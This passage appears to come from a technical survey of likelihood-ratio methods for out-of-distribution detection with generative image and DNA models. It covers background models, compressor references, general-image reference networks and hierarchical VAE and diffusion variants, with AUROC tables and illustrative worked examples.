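Suppose every input comes either from the training distribution, with density $P(x)$, or from an OOD distribution with a known density $Q(x)$. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, rejecting the inputs with the lowest $P(x)/Q(x)$ catches as many OOD inputs as possible at every false-alarm rate. The AUROC depends only on how a score orders the inputs, so any score that orders them the same way as $P(x)/Q(x)$ has the same AUROC.

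The density $P(x)$ alone gives this order if $Q(x)$ is constant, because the ratio is then proportional to $P(x)$. Bishop (1994) justified thresholding $P(x)$ under this assumption, and Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) extended his argument to the whole ROC curve in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Thresholding $P(x)$ is therefore also a likelihood ratio rule, with a uniform distribution of unfamiliar inputs in the denominator.

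For images, a uniform distribution means independent random pixels. Density models detect such images almost perfectly, but cameras don't produce them. With a few non-uniform distributions, the ratio and the density also rank inputs in the same order. If $Q$ is proportional to $\sqrt{P}$, the ratio $P/Q$ is also proportional to $\sqrt{P}$. But if $Q$ is proportional to $P^2$, so that unfamiliar inputs are concentrated in the densest regions, the ratio is proportional to $1/P$ and ranking by density gives exactly the reverse of the correct order. House numbers under a CIFAR-10 model come close to this case.

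Li and colleagues point out that $P(x)$ alone doesn't, in general, determine the ratio. They fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the features that an image classifier computes for ImageNet photographs, then gradually moved its covariance towards the identity matrix. As they did this, the mixture became a worse model of ImageNet, but OOD detection kept improving.

A likelihood ratio avoids Le Lan and Dinh's objection that densities depend on the coordinates, because an invertible change of coordinates divides both densities at a point by the same stretch factor, which cancels. If the reference has density $r(x)$, we can make it uniform by changing to coordinates that stretch space around $x$ by a factor of $r(x)$. The trained model's density $p(x)$ then becomes $p(x)/r(x)$, which is the likelihood ratio. Choosing a reference therefore amounts to choosing the coordinates in which to measure likelihood.

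### What is left when the entropy cancels

Nobody knows $Q$ in practice, so the reference model has to stand in for it. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem showed what this does to the entropy term that had troubled plain likelihood. Averaged over the unfamiliar data, both log-likelihoods contain the same term $-H(Q)$, so subtracting one from the other removes it:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\log p(x) - \log r(x)] = \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,r) - \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)$$

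This is the average number of bits that the trained model saves over the reference. The same holds for the familiar data, so the expected gap between the two data sets is

$$\big[\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,r) - \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,p)\big] + \big[\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p) - \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,r)\big]$$

The ratio ranks the data sets correctly on average exactly when the trained model saves more bits on average, relative to the reference, on familiar images than on unfamiliar ones. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's sufficient condition is that the trained model $p$ fits the familiar distribution $P$ well and the reference fits the unfamiliar distribution $Q$ at least as well as it fits $P$. The average saving is then larger on $P$ than on $Q$ by roughly $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)$ or more.

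The cancellation is only a partial explanation, because it happens with any reference, including useless ones. With a uniform reference over $N$ possible images, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,r)$ equals $\log N - H(Q)$, which brings the entropy back, and the ratio ranks images exactly as plain likelihood does. A reference identical to the trained model makes every log ratio zero, which is no better than guessing. A useful reference has to be about as good as the trained model on unfamiliar images and clearly worse on familiar ones.

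Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Resultant*, worked out when a ratio improves on plain likelihood. Replacing the likelihood with the ratio widens the expected gap by

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\log r(x)] - \mathbb{E}_P[\log r(x)]$$

Subtracting the reference model's log-likelihood shifts the comparison in the right direction only if the reference shares the trained model's error of giving the unfamiliar images higher likelihood. To correct the average ranking of the 2018 Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the reference would have to favour SVHN over CIFAR-10 by more than 1.075 bits per dimension. If the model is instead trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, its average ranking is already correct, and a reference that favours SVHN narrows the gap.

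The AUROC depends on how much scores vary between images as well as on the average gap. If scores were Gaussian and varied as much as the log-densities that Guth and colleagues measured, an average gap of 1 bit per dimension would give an AUROC of only 0.70. When two models assign high likelihood to broadly the same simple photographs, their scores share most of this variation, and subtracting one log-likelihood from the other removes the shared part. If the resulting ratios were also Gaussian, with a standard deviation of only 0.05 bits per dimension, an average gap of 0.2 bits would give an AUROC of 0.998.

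### Background and semantic parts

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, built a reference from the training data alone. They assume that every input $x$ has a background part $x_B$, which follows general statistics, and a semantic part $x_S$, which contains patterns specific to the training data. In a picture these might be the surroundings and the object. In a text they might be common function words and the words that carry the topic, and in a genome the general run of letters and the short recurring motifs. If the two parts are independent, then

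$$p(x) = p(x_B)\,p(x_S)$$

An unfamiliar picture with a lot of easy background can then get a high likelihood even if its semantic part fits badly. Dividing by the reference gives

$$\log\frac{p(x)}{r(x)} = \log\frac{p(x_B)}{r(x_B)} + \log\frac{p(x_S)}{r(x_S)}$$

The likelihood ratio of Ren and colleagues requires two conditions. The trained model and the reference model must predict the background equally well, so that the background term cancels. The trained model must also be more sharply peaked than the reference on the semantic part, since only the trained model was trained on data with that structure intact.

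The autoregressive models that Ren and colleagues used don't require background and object to be independent, which would be a strange assumption for photographs, since ships usually appear with water. The log-likelihood of these models is a sum over pixels, and one can sort its terms into background and semantic pixels without assuming anything. The prediction for a background pixel may still depend on earlier object pixels, but its terms cancel in the ratio as long as both models make the same prediction. The detector doesn't need to identify the background pixels, because the split is used only to explain why the method works.

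The background model has the same architecture as the trained model, but it learns from corrupted copies of the training images. Each pixel value is replaced with a random one with probability $\mu$, an idea Ren and colleagues took from genetic mutation. They found that a $\mu$ of 10 to 20% worked well in most of their experiments. They also tried penalizing the squares of the network's weights, with strength $\lambda$, to discourage it from memorizing detail. Neither model is trained on OOD data, but the detector has to run both. Bomatter and colleagues object to this extra computation and note that a suitable background model is not always easy to construct.

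### A picture of a hundred pixels

The following numbers are purely illustrative. Take two grey pictures of 10×10 pixels on a black background, one of a garment and one of a digit, and a model trained on clothing:

| | Garment | Digit |
|---|---|---|
| Empty pixels | 50 | 80 |
| Object pixels | 50 | 20 |
| Trained model, bits per empty pixel | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Trained model, bits per object pixel | 5 | 6 |
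| Trained model, total bits | 260 | 136 |
| Background model, bits per empty pixel | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Background model, bits per object pixel | 6 | 6 |
| Background model, total bits | 310 | 136 |
| Likelihood ratio, in bits | 50 | 0 |

The trained model needs more bits for each non-empty pixel of the digit than for each non-empty pixel of the garment. The digit still gets the higher likelihood, by 124 bits, because it has so many empty pixels. Both models give the empty pixels the same likelihood, so these pixels cancel in the ratio, and the garment's log-likelihood ratio is 50 bits higher than the digit's.

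Real background models cannot meet the first condition exactly. A model that has correctly learned that 30% of pixels are random can't give any value a probability much above 0.7, so it needs at least 0.51 bits even for a pixel in an empty corner. Suppose that the background model needs 0.7 bits for each empty pixel instead of 0.2. The ratio rises to 75 for the garment and 40 for the digit, with the larger increase for the digit because it has more empty pixels. If the trained model's advantage on garment pixels were also only 0.3 bits instead of 1, the two pictures would tie at 40. The correction therefore works only while that advantage adds more to the garment's ratio than the extra empty pixels add to the digit's.

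### Clothing, photographs and bacteria

Ren and colleagues tested the ratio with PixelCNN++ on two image pairs and with an LSTM, a recurrent network that predicts a sequence one letter at a time, on bacterial DNA. The table gives AUROCs averaged over ten training runs, with standard errors in brackets:

| Data pair | Likelihood | Ratio, corruption only | Ratio, corruption and weight penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
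| FashionMNIST to MNIST | 0.089 (0.002) | 0.973 (0.031) | 0.994 (0.001) |
| CIFAR-10 to SVHN | 0.095 (0.003) | 0.931 (0.032) | 0.930 (0.042) |
| Known to newly discovered bacteria | 0.626 (0.001) | 0.732 (0.015) | 0.755 (0.005) |

The ratio corrects both reversed image rankings, but the result for photographs varies more between runs than the average suggests. A standard error of 0.042 over ten runs implies a standard deviation of about 0.13. Since no AUROC can exceed 1, at least one run must have scored around 0.8 or lower. An ensemble of 20 ordinary classifiers, which need class labels, reached 0.946 on the same pair.

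On FashionMNIST, the evidence for the background explanation is fairly direct. An image's log-likelihood has a correlation of 0.85 with its share of zero-valued pixels, which form the black background. The digits with the highest likelihoods are mostly ones, and the clothing items with the highest likelihoods are mostly sandals. Both leave much of the image empty. When Ren and colleagues mapped each pixel's contribution, the background dominated the likelihood, while the objects dominated the ratio. The ratios for digits cluster around zero and those for clothing are mostly positive, as in the small example above. Typical shirts and bags have the highest ratios, and unusual items such as striped dresses have the lowest.

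The DNA study is a more realistic test because a classifier that identifies bacteria from fragments of DNA will constantly receive fragments from species that weren't in its training data. An estimated 60 to 80% of genomic sequences come from bacteria that are still unknown. Ren and colleagues trained on ten genera (groups of related species) discovered before 2011. They used 60 genera discovered between 2011 and 2016 to choose the settings, and another 60 discovered later for the final test. Every input was a fragment 250 letters long.

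Here the likelihood performed close to chance, though it did not reverse the ranking. The confounder was GC-content, the share of the letters G and C, which ranges from 16.5% to 75% among bacteria. Related bacteria tend to have similar GC-content, but it is a poor guide to whether a genus is new. It can also have a large effect on the likelihood. If G and C make up 75% of a fragment, a model fitted to this composition needs about 0.19 fewer bits per letter than if all four letters were equally common, or 47 fewer bits for the whole fragment. Ren and colleagues found that GC-content strongly affected the likelihood, while the likelihood ratio was roughly independent of it.

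With only 1% corruption and no weight penalty, the ratio's AUROC on the validation genera was just 0.551, as expected since the two models were then almost the same. The best settings gave 0.775. Also as expected, genera genetically further from the training genera were easier to detect, with a correlation of 0.570 between distance and AUROC, against 0.277 for an ensemble of 20 classifiers. AUROC still varied a lot between genera, and was, for example, 0.904 for *Moorea* but 0.591 for *Rhizobacter*.

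The DNA case is probably the best evidence for the background explanation, because biologists had defined GC-content long before anyone used it to explain likelihoods. The share of zero pixels is more ambiguous evidence, because an image with a large black area also compresses to a small file. On FashionMNIST, the background and complexity explanations therefore predict nearly the same thing.

### Photographs without a clear background

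CIFAR-10 has no equivalent of FashionMNIST's black background pixels. Grass behind a horse is background in the everyday sense, but a model can need as many bits to encode its texture as to encode the horse. Ren and colleagues' pixel maps for CIFAR-10 show background areas raising the likelihood, but they drew these maps only for the images with the highest likelihood. Those images would contain large smooth areas under almost any explanation of why their likelihood is high.

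One of their own comparison methods raises a more serious doubt. They trained a classifier to tell clean training images from corrupted ones and used its log-odds as the score. For equal numbers of clean and corrupted images, the log-odds of an ideal classifier equal the log of the ratio between the two densities, which is exactly what the background method is supposed to estimate. The classifier's AUROC was 0.455 on FashionMNIST to MNIST and 0.508 on CIFAR-10 to SVHN. (Ren and colleagues tuned its corruption rate separately, so the two methods may have used different rates.)

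A likely reason is that the classifier only has to detect stray pixels, and a clean house number has none. The true ratio between clean and corrupted training images therefore can't explain why the background method works. Its success must come from how the two density models generalize to images that neither has seen. This explanation doesn't depend on photographs having a background, and it fits the evidence that networks learn general rules for predicting a pixel from its neighbours. If the background model can still learn most of those rules from corrupted images, both models predict house numbers about equally well, and the model trained on clean images keeps its advantage mainly on the finer patterns of CIFAR-10.

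### Choosing the corruption rate

Ren and colleagues used some OOD images to choose $\mu$ and $\lambda$, though not for training. For CIFAR-10 they used grayscale versions of its images, and for FashionMNIST they used the letters of NotMNIST. The best $\mu$ for FashionMNIST was usually 0.3, above the range they recommend.

The NotMNIST results are much less impressive than those for digits:

| AUROC, FashionMNIST to NotMNIST | $\mu = 0.1$ | $\mu = 0.2$ | $\mu = 0.3$ |
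|---|---|---|---|
| No weight penalty | 0.358 | 0.426 | 0.795 |
| $\lambda = 10$ | 0.433 | 0.432 | 0.489 |
| $\lambda = 100$ | 0.414 | 0.777 | 0.798 |

Six of the nine settings do worse than guessing. NotMNIST and clothing are a useful test pair because Nalisnick and colleagues' PixelCNN gave them almost the same likelihood. There is little background advantage to remove, so detection has to come from the semantic part of the score.

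Ren and colleagues also tried choosing the settings without any real OOD data. They replaced 2% of the pixels in clothing pictures to simulate unfamiliar ones, and chose $\mu = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 100$ as a result. With these settings the AUROC on MNIST was still 0.958, and they conclude that the method is easy to tune. But in the table, the same settings score 0.414 on NotMNIST. A detector tuned this way would recognise digits as unfamiliar but would, more often than not, rank letters as more familiar than clothing.

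The results also depend on how the pixel values are scaled. Rescaling them to run from -1 to 1 before feeding them to the network lowered the AUROC on MNIST from 0.994 to 0.936, but made the results on CIFAR-10 more stable.

### The same ratio with a VAE

*Resultant* includes a rerun of the background method with a VAE in place of PixelCNN++:

| Data pair | VAE likelihood | VAE ratio |
|---|---|---|
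| FashionMNIST to MNIST | 0.235 | 0.961 |
| CIFAR-10 to SVHN | 0.249 | 0.298 |
| CIFAR-100 to SVHN | 0.077 | 0.246 |
| SVHN to CIFAR-10 | 0.999 | 0.979 |

With VAEs, the correction works almost as well as with PixelCNN++ on clothing and digits, where the background is easy to see. It barely helps when the models are trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, although PixelCNN++ reached an AUROC of 0.93 on that pair. The errors in the two VAE bounds may not cancel, so part of the failure may come from the model. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem also mention that earlier researchers found that ratio methods work poorly with VAEs.

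In the easy direction, from SVHN to CIFAR-10, the ratio slightly lowers accuracy, as the formula for the gain allows. The drop can be much larger in other cases. Kim and Yoon found that, with ResFlow, a likelihood ratio lowered the AUROC for MNIST to FashionMNIST from 0.979 to 0.087.

In his university lecture notes, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) still presents the background method as a considerable improvement on density alone, but says it doesn't fully solve the problem, because the user first has to discover the background statistics of the data and then train a model of them. Biologists had already identified such a statistic for DNA, but random pixel corruption is a guess about which statistics matter in photographs. The results with the VAE suggest that this guess doesn't suit every model.

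## Compressors and general image models as the reference

Serrà and colleagues used an ordinary image compressor as the reference, so they didn't have to guess how to corrupt the training images. A compressor needs no training, and it should have no special advantage on images of animals and vehicles.

Their score subtracts an image's compressed size from its negative log-likelihood:

$$S(x) = -\frac{\log_2 p(x)}{D} - L(x)$$

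As before, $L(x)$ is the compressed size in bits per dimension. The score $S$ is the log-likelihood ratio per dimension with its sign reversed, so a high $S$ marks an image as suspicious.

### A compressor as a probability model

Any predictive model can serve as a compressor. *The KoLMogorov Test* (2025) describes the standard method, arithmetic coding, which encodes an input in about $-\log_2 p(x)$ bits. Serrà and colleagues use the same link in the other direction. If a compressor $M_0$ turns an image into a file of $D\,L(x)$ bits, the image gets the probability

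$$p(x \mid M_0) = 2^{-D\,L(x)}$$

For any code that a decoder can read without ambiguity, these probabilities add up to at most one.

Now suppose that an image came either from the trained model $M$ or from the compressor's distribution. Bayes' rule gives the odds between them:

$$\log_2 \frac{p(M_0 \mid x)}{p(M \mid x)} = \log_2 p(x \mid M_0) - \log_2 p(x \mid M) + \log_2 \frac{p(M_0)}{p(M)}$$

If both are equally probable beforehand, the last term is zero, and dividing by $D$ gives $S$. The prior hardly matters for images, because even prior odds of a million to one would shift the result by only 20 bits, or 0.0065 bits per dimension.

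Serrà and colleagues connect the comparison with a compressor to Occam's razor. They regard the compressor as a universal model and the trained network as a simpler version of it, specialized for one kind of data. A plain unfamiliar image compresses to a short file, which offsets its high likelihood under the network. A complicated unfamiliar image gets low likelihood from both, but the compressor's should be higher. The network should assign higher likelihood than the compressor only to images like its training data.

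The Bayesian reading of $S$ is fairly loose. A full Bayesian comparison averages the likelihood over all possible parameter values, and this averaging penalizes needlessly flexible models. Serrà and colleagues treat the trained network's likelihood as an approximation to that average, but the network has only one set of parameters, so $S$ compares the lengths of two fixed codes.

### A horse and a house number

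The figures below are illustrative. They describe a photograph of a horse and one of a house number, a model trained on animals and vehicles, and two compressors, all in bits per dimension:

| | Horse | House number |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| Compressor A | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| $S$ with compressor A | -1.0 | -0.5 |
| Compressor B | 5.8 | 5.2 |
| $S$ with compressor B | -2.4 | -2.9 |

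Likelihood alone makes the house number look more familiar than the horse, by 1.1 bits per dimension. Compared with compressor A, the model saves 1.0 bit per dimension on the horse (384 bytes for the whole image) and 0.5 bits per dimension on the house number. The house number therefore has the higher $S$, which correctly ranks it as less familiar than the horse.

Compressor B fails because it gives the house number an advantage of only 0.6 bits, and that advantage has to exceed the model's 1.1 bits. B's files are larger for both pictures, but only the difference between the two sizes matters.

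### Zero as a threshold

If $S$ is above zero, the compressor needs fewer bits than the trained model, so the Bayesian reading suggests rejecting the image. Serrà and colleagues also list three other ways to use the score, which are to rank the inputs and inspect those with the highest scores, take a quantile of the training scores as the threshold, or tune a threshold on known OOD images. In their experiments, they report only AUROCs, which need no threshold.

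A threshold of zero on $S$ works for extreme images. The 2018 Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 needed 15.8 bits per dimension for random pixels, which take 8 bits per dimension to store uncompressed, so $S$ is about 7.8. For a grey square, Glow needed 0.589 bits per dimension and a good compressor needs almost none, so $S$ is again positive.

A zero threshold on $S$ does not work for photographs, because trained networks compress even many pictures unlike their training data better than general-purpose formats do. Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh measured average FLIF sizes for three datasets. Subtracting these from the average scores of their network trained on CIFAR-10 gives an average $S$ of -0.94 for CIFAR-10, -0.80 for SVHN and -0.50 for ImageNet32, so a zero threshold would accept a typical image from each. Using PNG instead of FLIF would lower SVHN's average by another 2.75 bits, so where zero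 falls depends more on the compressor than on the image.

Setting the threshold at a quantile of the scores on familiar images avoids this problem because it sets the false-alarm rate directly. Published results show why these images should be ones the model did not see in training.

### Results with FLIF

These are the AUROCs for models trained on CIFAR-10, with FLIF as the compressor:

| Images | Glow, likelihood | Glow, $S$ | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, $S$ |
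|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.024 | 1.000 | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| TrafficSign | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
| CIFAR-10 test | 0.564 | 0.618 | 0.506 | 0.514 |

The score corrects the reversed rankings for SVHN and Constant. It also helps a great deal with the traffic signs and portraits that were exceptions to the complexity explanation, because their smaller files and lower likelihoods both raise $S$. TinyImageNet images compress slightly worse than CIFAR-10 images, so the subtraction partly offsets the effect of their low likelihood, and the AUROC for PixelCNN++ falls.

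The last row should be 0.5, but Glow scores higher because the familiar images were its training images and it overfit them, as mentioned earlier. Using $S$ raises the score further, from 0.564 to 0.618. A likely reason is that the subtraction removes variation that the model and the compressor share, so Glow's small advantage on its training images stands out more. Part of the 0.736 for CIFAR-100 must also come from this overfitting.

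Schirrmeister and colleagues confirmed in correspondence with Serrà and colleagues that the original experiment used training images, and repeated it with test images and PNG. Their Glow model reached 0.754 on SVHN and 0.573 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.787 and 0.683 in the original paper with the same compressor.

### The choice of compressor

The SVHN figure for the original Glow depends heavily on the file format:

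| Data pair, Glow | PNG | JPEG2000 | FLIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to SVHN | 0.787 | 0.974 | 0.950 |
| CIFAR-10 to CelebA | 0.794 | 0.701 | 0.863 |
| CIFAR-10 to TinyImageNet | 0.710 | 0.875 | 0.716 |
| FashionMNIST to MNIST | 0.841 | 0.493 | 0.997 |

JPEG2000 gives the best result on house numbers but is no better than guessing on digits. Serrà and colleagues report a slight trend for better compressors to give better detection, but FLIF, which nearly always makes the smallest files, gives worse detection than JPEG2000 on two of these four pairs. Using the smallest of the three files for each image made no clear difference compared with FLIF. On the Bayesian reading, the smallest file should have been the best reference because it comes closest to a universal model. As with compressors A and B, detection depends on how much better a format compresses the unfamiliar images than the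 familiar ones, and a format that makes smaller files overall does not always have a larger gap between the two.

The density model matters much less on this pair, where models with quite different initial AUROCs all end up between 0.75 and 0.83 with PNG as the reference. The original PixelCNN++ also reached 0.787, and Schirrmeister and colleagues got 0.823 with theirs. Bomatter and colleagues' flow-matching model rose from 0.105 to 0.782, and a VAE that Li and colleagues trained for *Resultant* rose from 0.249 to 0.757.

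Even PNG sizes may not be comparable across papers. Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh measured average PNG sizes for SVHN and CIFAR-10 that differ by only 0.19 bits per dimension, which is too small a correction to undo a lead of about one bit. PNG allows each row of pixels to be filtered in different ways before compression, so different encoders or settings might explain the conflict.

In *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know*, Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues (2021) object that no compressor is best for all kinds of OOD data and that choosing one builds prior knowledge into the detector. Bomatter and colleagues add that less common types of data may have no suitable compressor. Their PNG results show that a poorly matched compressor can worsen detection on photographs too. For a model trained on CelebA and tested on SVHN, the AUROC fell from 0.179 to 0.077.

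Two later methods use complexity without simply subtracting it. In one, Osada and colleagues pair each training image's complexity with its log-density in a flow's noise space, and fit a mixture of Gaussians to the pairs. How likelihood should vary with complexity is then learned from the data, whereas $S$ gives a bit of complexity the same weight as a bit of likelihood. They leave out the volume term because it depends on complexity.

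Li and colleagues measure an image's complexity by how many components of a matrix decomposition are needed to approximate it to a given accuracy. Their correction grows with complexity up to a level set by the training data and then shrinks, so that it does not offset the low likelihood of very complicated images. They also rescale it to match the average likelihood. With a VAE, this correction reached 0.878 on CIFAR-10 to SVHN, better than PNG, but only 0.341 on FashionMNIST to MNIST, where PNG reached 0.990.

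### Larger models or smaller files

Serrà and colleagues also report that $S$ improves as Glow gets larger. They trained three sizes, described by the number of blocks and of flow steps per block, and labelled the results as PNG. The last column below comes from a different table in the same paper, which compares compressors for the largest model:

| Images | 2×16 | 3×16 | 3×32, as reported | 3×32 with PNG, from the compressor comparison |
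|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.765 | 0.783 | 0.950 | 0.787 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.641 | 0.685 | 0.736 | 0.683 |
| CelebA | 0.741 | 0.794 | 0.863 | 0.794 |
| FaceScrub | 0.697 | 0.755 | 0.859 | 0.750 |
| TrafficSign | 0.946 | 0.957 | 0.931 | 0.953 |

For every data set, the values reported for the largest model match its FLIF values in the compressor comparison to the third decimal. Its PNG values are almost the same as those of the 3×16 model.

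If the two smaller models used PNG, the increase from 0.783 to 0.950 on SVHN comes almost entirely from the change of compressor, and doubling the number of flow steps had almost no effect. A modest gain from 2×16 to 3×16 would remain. The paper does not mention a change of compressor; it is an inference from the numbers.

### A network trained on images in general

A compressor and a neural network exploit different regularities, so subtracting one's result from the other's leaves a remainder unrelated to familiarity. Schirrmeister and colleagues therefore used the same kind of network for both terms. They trained a general Glow model on a million pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, then continued training a copy of it on CIFAR-10. Their score is the log-likelihood under the CIFAR-10 model minus that under the general one.

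They use the term "domain prior" for the low-level regularities common to all photographs. They expect these regularities to cancel in the ratio, leaving what is specific to CIFAR-10.

With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and SVHN as the unfamiliar data, the AUROC rose from 0.088 to 0.939. The two models are nearly equal as density models. On CIFAR-10, the general Glow needs 3.41 bits per dimension and the specialized one 3.36, a difference of about 150 bits per image. The number of bits needed varies far more than that between individual photographs, but the two models share most of this variation, so it cancels in the likelihood ratio.

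The cancellation depends on using matching networks. The AUROCs for CIFAR-10 to SVHN with each reference were:

| Reference | Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.088 | 0.126 |
| PNG | 0.754 | 0.823 |
| Glow trained on Tiny Images | 0.939 | 0.948 |
| PixelCNN++ trained on Tiny Images | 0.166 | 0.944 |

Glow does hardly better with PixelCNN++ as its reference than with no reference. Schirrmeister and colleagues explain that PixelCNN++ needs far fewer bits than Glow for CIFAR images, while its advantage on house numbers is smaller. The reference therefore outperforms the specialized model most on the images that should look familiar.

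The same difference between architectures must help when they swap roles. The advantage of a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10 over a general Glow is largest on CIFAR images, partly because of its architecture. This pair's 0.948 is the highest value in the table, but it is weaker evidence about the domain prior than the 0.939 and 0.944 of the pairs with matched architectures.

Another result fits the assumed cause better. Glow's last scale, which holds most of the information about objects, detected SVHN well on its own, with an AUROC of 0.929. If the general model removes low-level regularities, it should have little to remove at that scale, and subtracting it lowered the AUROC to 0.836. On CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, where the low-level regularities are nearly the same, the full ratio only raised the AUROC from 0.517 to 0.668.

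A general image collection has to cover the right domain. Schirrmeister and colleagues trained a Glow model on one type of brain scan and tested it on three other types. The likelihood alone scored 0.533, the ratio to the Tiny Images model 0.683, and the ratio to a model trained on all four types 0.783. The best reference model had been trained on the scan types it was supposed to help detect, and a real user could not always arrange that. But one general model can serve many detectors, whereas Ren and colleagues' method needs a new background model for each training set.

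They also used the general pictures as negative examples in training, with the loss

$$-\lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log p_{\text{general}}(x) - \log p_{\text{CIFAR-10}}(x)}{T}\right)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the loss. The loss is small when a general picture $x$ has a much higher likelihood under the general model than under the CIFAR-10 model. Dividing by $T = 1000$ is necessary because log-likelihoods of whole images differ so much that $\sigma$ would otherwise nearly always be close to 0 or 1. After this training, the ratio reached 0.986, but the plain likelihood also reached 0.955, which leaves little reversal for a reference to correct.

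### The upper layers of a hierarchical autoencoder

Havtorn and colleagues obtained a reference from a single model, a hierarchical VAE, which represents an image with several layers of random codes, from $z_1$ at the bottom to $z_L$ at the top. The bottom layers have many dimensions and encode fine detail, while the top layers have few and encode more of the overall content. To generate an image, the model draws the top code first and then each lower code given the ones above it.

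The usual lower bound on the log-likelihood, $\mathcal{L}$, uses an encoder network to infer all the codes from the image. The alternative bound $\mathcal{L}^{>k}$ infers only the codes above layer $k$ and lets the model fill in the lower ones as it would when generating. The score is the difference:

$$\mathrm{LLR}^{>k}(x) = \mathcal{L}(x) - \mathcal{L}^{>k}(x)$$

A high value is suspicious here. It means that the image has details that the model would not have produced from its overall content.

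Each bound equals $\log p(x)$ minus a KL divergence between the codes it used and the codes that the model really implies for the image, $p(z \mid x)$. The subtraction therefore removes $\log p(x)$ completely:

$$\mathrm{LLR}^{>k}(x) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(z_{\le k} \mid z_{>k})\,q(z_{>k} \mid x)\,\big\|\,p(z \mid x)\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\big\|\,p(z \mid x)\big)$$

Here $q$ is the encoder's distribution, and averaging over many samples from it can make the second term negligible. This score measures how poorly the top codes alone account for the image. It discards the likelihood entirely, whereas a compressor or a general network cancels only the part of the likelihood that it shares with the trained model.

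The assumption is that unfamiliar images have ordinary low-level features but unusual content. Reconstructions make this plausible. A model trained on FashionMNIST reproduces digits well from all its layers of codes, but when it has to fill in the lower layers itself, the digits turn into something like clothing. In a model of celebrity portraits, sunglasses first become ordinary glasses and then disappear as more layers are filled in. Havtorn and colleagues say the score would probably fail on data that differ only in low-level statistics.

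They tested a four-layer model, HVAE, and a ten-layer one, BIVA, both trained on CIFAR-10. The averages are in bits per dimension, and the last two columns follow from the first three:

| Model and images | $\mathcal{L}$ | $\mathcal{L}^{>1}$ | $\mathcal{L}^{>2}$ | $\mathrm{LLR}^{>1}$ | $\mathrm{LLR}^{>2}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HVAE, CIFAR-10 | 3.74 | 17.8 | 54.3 | 14.1 | 50.6 |
| HVAE, SVHN | 2.62 | 10.2 | 64.0 | 7.6 | 61.4 |
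| BIVA, CIFAR-10 | 3.46 | 8.74 | 19.7 | 5.3 | 16.2 |
| BIVA, SVHN | 2.35 | 6.62 | 25.1 | 4.3 | 22.8 |

The three bounds appear as negative log-likelihoods, so a lower value means a more likely image. With two layers filled in, house numbers have the higher average score in both models. The AUROC is 0.811 for HVAE and 0.891 for BIVA.

The ranking is still reversed when only the bottom layer is filled in. The finest details of a house number are easier to guess than those of a CIFAR-10 picture, so simplicity also affects this score until $k$ is large enough. Havtorn and colleagues report the $k$ with the highest AUROC for each data set, but choosing $k$ this way requires labelled OOD images. For practical use, they suggest flagging an image if its score is unusual for any $k$. Their AUROCs do not measure how well that rule works.

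They also computed $S$ for the same HVAE and got 0.833, slightly better than the 0.811 of their own ratio, so a reference that uses the model's hierarchy had no advantage over a file format on this pair. A later adaptive version of the hierarchical ratio reached 0.942 in the comparison by Li and colleagues.

### Low noise levels as the reference

Diffusion models offer a similar split between detail and content, because at high noise the network has to rely on the overall shape of an image. In *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, Goodier and Campbell (2023) used the low levels of a single model as the reference. Their complexity-corrected likelihood ratio is

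$$\mathrm{CCLR} = \mathcal{L}^{<k} - \mathcal{L}^{<T}$$

where $\mathcal{L}^{<k}$ is the average error in predicting the added noise at levels below $k$, and $\mathcal{L}^{<T}$ is the average over all $T = 1000$ levels. A low value is suspicious, because it means that the errors at high noise are large compared with those at low noise. The method assumes that complexity distorts mainly the low levels, where a plain image makes the noise easy to predict.

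On CIFAR-10 to SVHN, the ratio reached 0.964 with $k$ at half of $T$, and between 0.947 and 0.960 for four smaller values. But the uncorrected average already scored 0.941, so there was almost nothing to correct. Other diffusion models, such as the one Kamkari and colleagues tested, give SVHN images higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images.

The uncorrected score is probably too far from a likelihood to show the reversal. Goodier and Campbell use absolute errors instead of squared ones and give the highest noise level three times the weight of the lowest, whereas a true likelihood bound puts much more weight on low noise. Their score therefore gives less weight to fine detail even before any correction. The paper also seems inconsistent on this point, because it describes the errors on CIFAR-10 as higher than those on SVHN at every noise level, which should have produced an AUROC below 0.5.

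The results for clothing and digits are easier to interpret. A model trained on FashionMNIST predicts the noise better on digits at low noise levels and better on clothing at high ones, as the method assumes. The uncorrected average scored 0.784, and the ratio separated the two data sets completely when $k$ was at most a third of $T$.

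## What the corrections repair, what they break, and likelihood beyond pixels

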